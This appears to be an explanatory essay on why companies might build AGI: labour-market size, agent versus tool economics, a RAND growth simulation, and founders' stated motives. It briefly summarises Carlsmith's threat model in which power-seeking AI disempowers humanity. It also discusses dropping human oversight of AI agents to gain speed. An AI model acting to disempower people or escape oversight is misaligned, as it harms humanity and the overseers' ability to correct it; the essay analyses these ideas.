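# Economic incentives for building AGI and the size of the labour market it would address

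## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Several large companies are spending heavily to build it, and a common explanation is economic. People all over the world work for wages, and the owner of a machine that could do the same work could charge for it and collect part of that money. On this view, someone will build AGI because it would be profitable.

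The argument contains two claims. The first is that companies will build AGI more because they expect a commercial return than out of curiosity. The second is that the potential return is as large as the world's wage bill, meaning everything paid for human work in a year.

The claim about size often comes from people who are raising or investing money. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduced a startup that makes simulated workplaces for training AI, and described its market as the total that workers earn, around $60 trillion a year worldwide. *Services*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, applies the same method to individual trades. It defines the market for an AI "autopilot", a product that delivers finished work, as everything that buyers in a trade spend on labour, in-house or outsourced. Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at the investment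 firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, told the Financial Times that AI "captures labour spend", whereas ordinary business software competes for IT budgets. The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software* links this reasoning to a funding round for Anthropic, a leading AI developer. In that case the belief about size directly strengthens the motive, which may be why people rarely separate the two.

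The claim about motive can be true even if the claim about the wage bill is false. A company that expects to sell AI for a small fraction of the wages it replaces may still have a very good business, and reason enough to build. Investors who overestimate the prize tenfold also fund the same data centres as investors who estimate it correctly. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, points out that scaling laws, the regularities that link computing power and data to a model's performance, give developers and investors some ability to predict their returns. This has no bearing on the size of the wage bill, but it supports the claim about motive, with the caveat that scaling laws predict only performance, and returns also depend on customers paying for it.

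Even if the prize is as large as the wage bill, a government might build AGI first for military reasons, or a group of researchers might build it to see whether they could. Companies might stay away because they expect rivals to copy the system and compete the profit down to nothing. A company that spends like a profit-seeker can also give another reason for its spending. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, attributes OpenAI's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity. The size of the prize isn't enough to establish whether that explanation is true.

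### AGI as a kind of worker

AGI has been defined by the work it could do since the term was first used. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The best-known definition of this kind today is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

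The economist Pascual Restrepo gives a more exact one. For Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, AGI makes it "feasible to perform all economically valuable work using compute", compute being the capacity of the world's chips and data centres. Restrepo writes the quantity of any kind of work that gets done as

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the compute, and α is the amount of compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no quantity of computing will do the job. AGI, in this sense, is the state of knowledge in which α is finite for every kind of work.

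Restrepo's definition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter because it covers all work rather than most. It is also much looser, because it requires only that a machine could do the work, however much energy or computing that takes. Restrepo says explicitly that feasible does not mean practical, and that an economy with AGI might leave some tasks to people because computing is too scarce to use on them.

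Both definitions leave a lot unspecified. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the charter does not specify the occupations, quality of work, amount of supervision, cost or deadline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody knows what "most" means. This matters because a system that could do every office job but no farm work might meet the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours.

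The range of valuable human work also changes, because people move to other paid work when machines take over a task. In the early 1900s, when most people worked in agriculture, the charter's wording would have described the internal combustion engine, according to *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The joke is not quite fair, because an engine is hardly "highly autonomous", but it illustrates the problem. Some forecasters avoid it by specifying a year. Aguilera Briones cites a threshold that is met when it becomes feasible to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

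Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it can do physical work. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) defines AGI by cognitive tasks and adds capable robots as a further assumption. Restrepo includes physical work from the start, on the premise that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous, although Morris and colleagues take the company's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it did not mean to include robots. The choice affects the claim about size because the world's wage bill includes the pay of builders, nurses and farm workers, and an AGI limited to cognitive tasks could not do much of their work.

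Some jobs may also resist automation because customers want a person. Restrepo doubts that there are many, arguing that an AI therapist that matched the best human ones, never tired and was always available would make up for the missing human touch, even if it took a great deal of compute. In *Discussion*, a reply to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give professional athletes as a counterexample, because spectators pay to watch human struggle, which no amount of compute can replace. They seem right about athletes. They also concede that this may not matter much for growth, and suggest a weaker definition, under which AGI need only do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit. However, a count of the wages paid for work that machines could do must still exclude athletes' pay.

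The word "economically" makes the largest exclusion, because it leaves out unpaid work such as a parent's childcare, even though the same work counts when a nanny does it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) repeats an objection from Morris and colleagues that defining AGI by economic value assumes other work is worth less. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) names care, friendship, parenting and citizenship among the activities that stay valuable when nobody pays for them.

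Some researchers define AGI without reference to the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard and says that it does not directly predict automation. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which also works with cognitive abilities, grants that a generally intelligent system could be economically useless, for instance because it cost too much to run, while a narrow system for drug discovery could be very valuable. In contrast, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions leaked documents containing a "$100 billion definition of AGI" between Microsoft and OpenAI, which is based on a sum of money rather than on work, as in OpenAI's charter.

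The work-based definition best suits an argument about commercial incentives, because a system could pass a test of memory or reasoning without being something anyone would buy. But it risks making the argument circular, since a system defined as able to do what people pay for would almost by definition be worth something. Whether AGI would be worth more than it costs is still an empirical question.

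### The clerk and the machine

The standard definition of the labour share, given in the International Labour Organization's *Indicator 10.4.1* (2023), is employees' pay plus the labour income of the self-employed, divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. Employees' pay includes benefits in kind and employers' social insurance contributions, but not payroll taxes. A self-employed baker's income is partly pay for baking and partly a return on owning the oven, and only the first part counts. Unpaid voluntary work counts as zero. The wage bill is the numerator of this fraction, so a country with a GDP of $100 billion and a labour share of one half has a wage bill of $50 billion.

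Suppose a firm pays a clerk $50,000 a year, and replaces the clerk with a machine that a developer offers for $5,000 a year. The machine costs the developer $3,000 a year to run. The developer's annual revenue is the $5,000 the firm pays, and its profit is the $2,000 left after running costs, ignoring for now what it cost to invent the machine.

The firm would have paid up to $50,000 for the machine, because the clerk would have cost that much, but it paid only $5,000. The difference of $45,000 is consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain by paying less than the most they would have paid. The firm may not keep this gain for long. If its competitors buy the same machine, all the firms will have to cut their prices, and the gain will pass to their customers.

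The clerk loses a salary of $50,000, and the outcome for society depends heavily on what the clerk does next.

| Gain or loss per year | Clerk finds a job producing and paying $40,000 | Clerk finds no work |
|---|---|---|
| The firm and its customers | +$45,000 | +$45,000 |
| The developer | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| The clerk | −$10,000 | −$50,000 |
| Everyone together | +$37,000 | −$3,000 |

The bottom right figure covers the case where the firm gets the same paperwork as before, $3,000 goes on chips and electricity, and nobody produces anything new. It puts no value on the clerk's free time. The totals in the bottom row don't depend on the price of the machine. For example, a developer without rivals could charge $49,000, keep $46,000 as profit and leave the firm $1,000 better off.

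The total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer, so it depends heavily on price. Suppose there are 1,000 such clerks. Barnett and colleagues' method would put the market at $50 million, the clerks' total wages. But a developer that replaced every clerk at $5,000 a machine would take in only $5 million. It could reach $50 million by charging as much as the clerks earned, but then firms would have no reason to switch. Otherwise, firms would have to want ten times as much clerical work once it became cheaper. Demand could grow that much or more, so the wage bill is not a strict upper limit on revenue.

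### Private and social return

The developer's $2,000 is a private return, the gain to whoever builds the machine. The bottom row of the table shows the social return, the gain to everyone, including the builder. Economists usually express both as a rate on the money invested. The developer earns $2,000 in both columns, but the social return is many times that in the left-hand column and negative in the right-hand one.

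Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, explain why the social and private returns to inventions in general differ. Users gain more than they pay, imitators profit from the inventor's idea, and later inventors build on it, which all raise the social return above the private one. Other effects lower the social return relative to the private one. A new product may mainly take customers from an older one, which economists call business stealing. Rival laboratories may pay for the same research twice, and ideas found today can make the next ones more expensive to find.

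Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010) compared the spread of knowledge with business stealing in data on American firms, and found that the spread of knowledge had the larger effect. Their result concerns ordinary corporate research and may not apply to a technology whose purpose is to replace workers. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm gains by replacing its staff with AI, but the dismissed workers then spend less, and all firms share the lost sales. In the extreme case, every firm dismisses all its workers, although the firms would all have earned more if they had all held back. The private return in this model goes to the firms that buy AI, and the model leaves out a great deal to isolate this one effect.

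A profit-seeking company decides whether to build AGI based on its private return, so the good or harm that AGI might do for the world is only weak evidence of whether the company will build it.

### From wages to profit

Getting from what people earn to what a developer could keep involves four quantities, and the example of the 1,000 clerks illustrates them all. The wage bill is what the human work costs, which is $50 million here.

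The addressable share is the part of the wage bill paid for work that AI could do at a given time and cost. If the machine can handle 400 of the 1,000 jobs at a worthwhile price, the share is 40%, or $20 million. The definition includes cost because ability alone does little to determine which tasks firms give to AI. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the tasks a machine could in principle perform from those that firms actually hand over after considering cost, profitability and the difficulty of changing. Thompson and colleagues expect this gap to last in many fields, since in 2025 many tasks still cost orders of magnitude more to do with AI than with people.

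Economic value is what society as a whole gains when machines do the work. If all 400 displaced clerks find jobs like the one in the table, that gain is $14.8 million a year. Economic value could exceed the wages replaced if cheap clerical work lets firms do things that nobody could afford before.

Captured profit is the part that the developer keeps, in this case $2,000 on each of the 400 machines, or $800,000. That is less than 2% of the wage bill. The consultancy BCG's *AI and the Future of Software* contains a similar funnel, which starts with the value of all labour, removes the work that AI agents cannot do, and ends with what businesses would spend on AI applications. That spending is the seller's revenue, and a seller can have large revenue and no profit. Captured profit is not always the smallest of the four amounts. A developer with no rivals that charged $49,000 for each of the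 400 machines would make a profit of $18.4 million. This is more than the whole economic value, and the excess would come out of the clerks' lost pay.

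## The argument that profit will lead to general and autonomous AI

People who expect companies to build AGI for profit tend to rely on the same argument, although they rarely write it out in full. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Labour is the largest cost in the economy.
2. A developer can sell a general system in every sector.
3. A system that works alone saves its buyer a wage, while a tool saves only some of a worker's time.
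4. If one developer abstains, a rival will build the system instead.
5. Investors will therefore keep paying for development until AGI exists.

Parts of this argument are older than the companies that now build AI. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good asked what an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could outdo the cleverest person at any intellectual task, would be worth. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested, not very seriously, that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He was estimating the machine's value to society rather than the profit to its owners, and was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

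The economist Robin Hanson came closer to the commercial argument in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008). Farming and later industry had each made the economy grow many times faster than before, and Hanson argued that machines able to do almost any human job might do so again. Because factories can build machines much faster than people can raise and train new workers, the world economy might double in weeks or months instead of about 15 years.

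In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes incentives one of six premises in an argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He assumes that people will have strong reasons to automate highly skilled work, and asks whether they will do it with systems that make and carry out their own plans, guided by a broad understanding of the world.

The most direct version of this argument comes from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which calls on governments to prevent AGI. Aguirre, a physicist, writes that until the past five years or so, AI was largely an academic subject and research was driven mostly by curiosity. Private investment overtook public investment in about 2018 or 2019, and some of the world's largest companies now direct the work. These companies could make money from AI that falls well short of AGI, but Aguirre argues that they want AGI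 because it can "directly, one-for-one, replace workers".

According to Aguirre, companies and investors avoid saying this in public but are frank about it in private. This is one person's account, but some public statements are consistent with it. Aguirre quotes a call for new companies in which the startup investor Y Combinator contrasts older business software, which made workers "incrementally more efficient", with AI agents that "automate the work entirely".

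### One product for every trade

The premise about labour costs is the least controversial of the four. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, uses the conventional assumption that 35% of an advanced economy's output goes to owners of capital, which leaves 65% for labour. Aguirre reasons that labour makes up a substantial part of the costs of a $100 trillion world economy, so capturing even a fraction of that spending would bring in trillions of dollars a year. However, high spending on labour attracts a seller only if the seller can offer a replacement for less. Labour was about as large a cost in 1990, when hardly any company was trying to build AGI. The difference now is that companies believe a machine could do the work.

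A company with a general system also doesn't have to choose a market because, as Aguirre points out, it can try every sector at once. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that the more tasks people can delegate to a system, the stronger their incentive to create it. This is partly because training a model is a fixed cost. A model that costs $10 billion to train must earn back the full amount from one trade if it serves only that trade, but an average of just $100 million from each if it serves a hundred.

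Generality also has a commercial drawback. If every leading developer has a system that can keep accounts, they can all sell to accountants. A company that built a general system to reach more customers will then face the same few competitors in every market.

The products themselves may also not need to be general. Y Combinator wants "vertical" agents, which each serve a single trade, and thought the opportunity might produce another 100 companies worth at least a billion dollars each. Such companies can build on someone else's general model, so they add to the demand for general models. But they could also do very well if AI became excellent at a hundred trades and was never able to do the others.

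### Agents and tools

Autonomy has caused much more disagreement than generality. An agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, while a tool needs a person to operate it, and Aguirre thinks this greatly affects what buyers will pay. According to Aguirre, the companies believe that a person won't spend thousands of dollars a year on software that makes them more productive, but a company will spend that much to replace the person.

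A very good tool can save firms most of the wages that an agent would, and its seller could charge accordingly. The 1,000 clerks together earn $50 million a year. If a tool made each of them ten times as fast and firms wanted no more paperwork than before, the firms could keep 100 clerks and save $45 million in wages. An agent that needed no clerks would save them only $5 million more.

The better case for agents is about speed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to processes that include a person. If the person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up the other steps can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision a trading algorithm makes, so improving the algorithm can never make trading more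 than twice as fast.

The law also implies that human involvement slows work down by a larger factor as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes 30 minutes to write a report and a person takes 30 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would double the speed. If a better system writes the report in one minute, dropping the check would make the process 31 times as fast. Buyers might then accept an agent that does somewhat worse work.

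People can also become a source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's errors, some as trivial as a misclick. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas an employer who stops having a lawyer check contracts may not find out for years whether that was wise.

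Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because choosing actions helps them learn. A system that can decide which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one that can't make these choices. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well. This is a good reason to think the best agent would match the best tool, but buyers also care about cost and risk. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

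Thompson adds that giving detailed instructions takes work. A lawyer whose car makes an odd noise asks a mechanic to fix it, which is easier than diagnosing the fault and telling the mechanic exactly what to do. An AI system that can work out the steps from the goal saves its user the same effort. This benefit applies even when speed doesn't matter, and it seems to be the most general reason for wanting agents.

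Carlsmith likewise puts most weight on usefulness, since selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions by their likely results. Carlsmith also describes how companies could end up with agents that nobody had asked for. The cheapest way to automate many jobs might be to train one planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job. A system that developers trained for something else, such as predicting text, might also unexpectedly learn to plan. Carlsmith counts both as incentives, and compares them to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Sellers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

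Carlsmith is cautious about all of this. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require much planning, specialised systems may need less planning than general ones, and the risks of agents may put some buyers off. Carlsmith also has the impression that people have often been wrong when they predicted that machines would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it.

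Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, builds on doubts like these to propose an alternative to AGI called "comprehensive AI services". This is a large collection of systems that each focus on some task and that together could do anything an AGI could. One service would develop new services, so the collection could extend itself to any job that came up. Drexler compares this to a self-driving car that talks to its passengers, with separate components for vision, planning and speech.

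In a chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argues that customers pay for services, and that it is hard to see what anyone would gain by combining all of them into one autonomous agent, which would be harder to build and control. Independent systems can also check each other's work. Drexler still calls agents "useful products" in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the transcript of a talk, but says they are not central to the picture. Drexler also expects that people will build AGI "unless actively prevented", even though the market has little need for it. Many people want to build it, and advanced services would make it easier.

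This disagreement matters less to the argument from profit than it may seem. A set of services that covered every job would meet Restrepo's definition of AGI and replace wages as a unified agent would, even if no part of it was one. The set might also behave like an agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with separate systems that generate plans, predict their effect on long-term earnings, predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and split them into tasks. The combination would be trying to raise the company's earnings, although no single system in it would be. Drexler's design does affect control, because a company could give some of those roles to people, though that would slow the work down.

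The market has so far moved in Gwern's direction. Thompson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer coding agents, and that Anthropic advertises that its agent can work continuously on a single task for several hours. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, says developers make AI agentic because "it makes business sense" and users want it. However, programmers can often check an agent's work by running tests, and buyers may be slower to give up oversight in trades where mistakes are hard to detect.

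### RAND's simulation of two economies

Sytsma tried to quantify the difference between agents and tools by simulating an economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme assumptions. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can do whole jobs and conduct research by itself, and firms can get more of it by buying more computers. Both worlds start with the same population, capital and technology.

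Output in Tool World is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

and in Agent World it is

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents doing ordinary work, and α is capital's share of 35%. Each agent does the work of ω people, and Sytsma let ω vary from 1 to 10. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, it can grow faster than the hardware does, as computing gets cheaper.

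Technology improves in both worlds as researchers find new ideas, which get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, the agents also join the research workforce.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average GDP in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) |
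|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. By 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large, which Sytsma elsewhere rounds to "nearly four times larger".

An economy that grew by 5.8% a year for 20 years would end up only about twice as large as one that grew by 2.0%. At the median rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large. The average is much higher, largely because in a few extreme runs Agent World becomes several orders of magnitude richer than Tool World. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

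The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support, and next on the share of income the economy spent on computing. They also depended on the agents' share of the research workforce. Growth rose only slightly when that share was below a quarter, but when it was at least 90%, the advantage over Tool World exceeded 25 percentage points a year by 2045. If the real economy worked like this, a society that stopped at AI assistants would miss most of the gain.

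There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Tool World's output equation has no term for software that makes an ordinary worker faster, so tools can help only by speeding up research. The size of the human population limits both production and research. Sytsma acknowledges that these assumptions make the direction of the result unsurprising. The model also treats agents as perfect substitutes for workers, although Sytsma cites studies in which current AI complements human labour. It further assumes that workers can change jobs without difficulty and that developers already know how to keep autonomous AI safe. Sytsma therefore presents the gap as an upper bound on the economic gain, not a forecast.

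The assumption about safety matters most to anyone who would cite the 3.8 points as a reason to build agents. Sytsma calculated that a planner would prefer Tool World if the benefits missing from the model, such as safety, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, since one of those benefits might be avoiding human extinction.

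Unlike this planner, a company choosing between a tool and an agent would keep only part of the extra growth and bear only part of the harm if something went wrong. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what society might gain from agents than of what a developer would find profitable.

### When automation pays firms but not society

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and Erik Brynjolfsson have warned that firms may automate more than is good for society. An employer compares the price of a machine with the wage it replaces and has little reason to consider what happens to the worker afterwards. If the clerk finds no other work, the firm and its customers gain $45,000 a year, but society as a whole loses $3,000.

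Taxes can make this worse. If a government taxes wages more heavily than equipment, as the United States does, a firm may save money by buying a machine that is no more productive than the worker it replaces. Brynjolfsson has also criticised the ambition to build machines that imitate people, arguing that AI that extends what people can do could create more value and leave workers with more bargaining power.

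If these economists are right, there is reason to regret the outcome that the argument from profit predicts, but it is no less likely, because firms act on their own gain and not on society's loss. A tax system that favours machines even strengthens the incentive to build AGI, because employers will pay more for it. The objection could weaken the prediction only if it led governments to change that incentive, for instance by taxing wages less or machines more.

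### Rivals and investors

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that one company's scruples about building general and autonomous AI make no difference, because a rival will always step in. It supports this with cases in which people invented similar things at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the 1930s. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

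The history supports them up to a point. Two people could invent the telephone at once partly because neither needed much money. Aguirre estimates that the current effort to build AI costs several times as much as the Apollo programme, and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so few organisations could replace a developer that dropped out. As long as some can, one company's withdrawal will probably change little, but a government can supervise a small group much more easily than a large one. Aguirre proposes doing this with legal caps on computing power, enforced partly through the chips themselves.

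A rival also has to expect a profit, and some companies may stay out because they fear competition will eliminate that profit. Governments could pursue AGI instead, because they don't need to make a profit. According to Aguirre, military and intelligence leaders see AGI as perhaps the most significant change in warfare since nuclear weapons. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire it. Rivalry between states would make AGI more likely, but for reasons mostly unrelated to wages or sales.

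The conclusion that investors will keep paying until AGI exists is weaker than the premises, because the prospect of a large profit doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the product. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would earn a fortune, but drug companies have searched for decades without finding one. Investors and governments have also lost patience with AI before. Aguirre recalls that the optimism of the 1960s and the 1980s ended in "AI winters" when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised.

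Aguirre expects the current wave to be different, because AI already outperforms people in many areas and sells well. Each success attracts money to build a better system, and AI now helps to develop it. This cycle would stop if a new generation of models cost more than customers would pay for the improvement. Investors might then settle for profitable agents that fell well short of AGI.

### Technologies that people held back

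Barnett and colleagues not only predict that companies will try, but also argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. According to Fortune, all three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, before starting Mechanize, so they know the subject well. They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Mechanize aims to automate work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

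The research group AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples, meaning technologies that people held back even though they could have gained from them. Barnett and colleagues discuss two such cases, nuclear power and human cloning.

Regulation has greatly restricted nuclear power in the United States. Barnett and colleagues argue that this happened because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams can supply much the same electricity for nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison for AGI, because no other weapon is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

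The result of this test depends on whether AGI has a good substitute. Human workers are an obvious one, since AGI is by definition able to do what they do, and AI tools are another. If AGI cost about as much as a worker's salary, a country that banned it would lose little. If it did the same work for a tenth of the price, that country's firms would lose business to foreign competitors, and the ban would be hard to maintain. Whether AGI resembles nuclear power therefore depends on its price and on how much AI tools can do without it.

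AGI does resemble nuclear power in one respect that Barnett and colleagues leave out. Like a reactor, a data centre full of specialised chips is large, expensive and easy for a regulator to find. But once a model is trained, anyone who has the file can copy it. They do mention the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Governments that wanted to hold AGI back would probably have to act before a developer trained it.

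Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for an argument about profit. Governments funded them for military reasons, and no company would have developed them to sell on an open market. They are evidence that states will build something that gives them overwhelming power, not that the market will.

Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample. Their explanation is that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. A cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, whereas a firm could use AGI on the day it bought it. So the ban on cloning is weak evidence that people can resist a technology that brings a quick advantage.

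Cloning stopped partly because its benefits were delayed, but also because many people found the idea repugnant and governments banned it before anyone had built an industry around it. AI already has an industry, and Aguirre says its companies fight "tooth-and-nail" against any substantial regulation. This makes AGI harder to hold back than cloning was, but the reason is political rather than technological.

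Barnett and colleagues propose a general rule that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. This rule is difficult to test, because whenever people do hold a technology back, one can say that its advantages must have been too slow or too small. In their examples of failure, Catholic monarchies tried to control printing, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted encryption. In each case the technology already existed and others only had to copy it, which is easier than building something for the first time.

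Other critics object to the determinism itself. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can still influence which technologies arrive first, an approach known as differential technological development. Kulveit, in a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks that it is becoming more so and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. Neither shows that governments will manage this with AGI, but both show that the essay relies on a political assumption that the history of invention can't establish.

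Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and a delay could matter a great deal. In the median case of Sytsma's simulation, letting agents start to multiply a year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's GDP. A year's delay might cost a similar amount if the agents are safe. Aguirre does not assume they are safe, and thinks that people should not build such systems until they know how to control them.

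## What AGI builders and their funders say they want

The people building AGI mostly say they are doing it for reasons other than profit. Their public statements are weak evidence of their motives, but a lawsuit has released years of private emails between OpenAI's founders, in which money, fear and ambition are harder to separate.

### Two surveys of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every project in the world working on AGI, defined as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It found 45 by searching technical surveys, the field's main journal and conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise, adding the company database Crunchbase and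 the code-sharing site GitHub. It found 72 active projects and concluded that at least 70 had been active in 2017.

Both surveys recorded each project's goals for AGI. A "humanitarian" goal meant benefiting humanity, for instance by reducing poverty or disease. An "intellectualist" goal, the category closest to curiosity, meant building AGI as an intellectual achievement or as a way to gain knowledge. "Profit" meant making money for the builders. A project could have several goals, so the columns below add up to more than the number of projects.

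| Stated goal | The 45 projects found in 2017 | The 70 projects now known from 2017 | The 72 projects of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Transhumanist (to benefit advanced beings, perhaps including the AGI) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ecocentric (to benefit ecosystems) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None found | 10 | 17 | 18 |

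Only three of the 72 projects in 2020 gave profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies. The number is low largely because of how Fitzgerald and colleagues coded the statements. They counted only explicit statements by a project's own members, so a company that advertised AGI as a business product did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. They also excluded statements by parent companies, such as Google's about its laboratory DeepMind. They accept that more of the companies probably wanted profit than said so, though three (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM) explicitly rejected it.

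Stated goals varied with the type of institution. Of the 15 academic projects, 12 stated intellectual goals, while 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated a goal of benefiting humanity. This may be because universities attract curious people and companies attract philanthropists. Professors also have to impress other researchers, and companies have to appeal to the public, so both probably word their goals to suit their audience.

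Most of the apparent shift from intellectual to humanitarian goals over the three years between the first and last columns comes from the wider search, which found many more companies. Among projects found by the wider search in both years, humanitarian goals rose only from 33 to 38 and intellectual ones fell from 28 to 26.

These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. They gave a programmer's hobby project the same weight as DeepMind, and 53 of the 72 projects in 2020 were in the two smallest size classes, which had at most about 15 full-time staff. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Musk's xAI did not yet exist.

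### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was one of its main early donors. He later sued the company, alleging that it had betrayed its original nonprofit structure. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' emails, which became public through the case and OpenAI's own releases.

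In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk was just as worried about Google, and wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Both men treated the likelihood that someone else would build AGI as a reason to start a nonprofit, whereas Barnett and colleagues use the same premise to argue that a company's scruples are pointless.

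The plan also included financial rewards. In his first email, Altman promised researchers "startup-like compensation if it works", and a month later he suggested paying them partly in shares of Y Combinator's startups, so their gains would not depend on what they built. OpenAI soon settled on a salary of $275,000 for the founding team, plus a small stake in those startups. According to an email from Greg Brockman, another founder, Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one team member about $1.25 million a year. Turning down that much money is better evidence of a motive than a mission statement, especially as nobody could yet own shares in OpenAI.

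The founders also knew that a mission was useful. While drafting the launch announcement, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The draft described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" and acknowledged that OpenAI paid less than its competitors. A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote that sharing all the research was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

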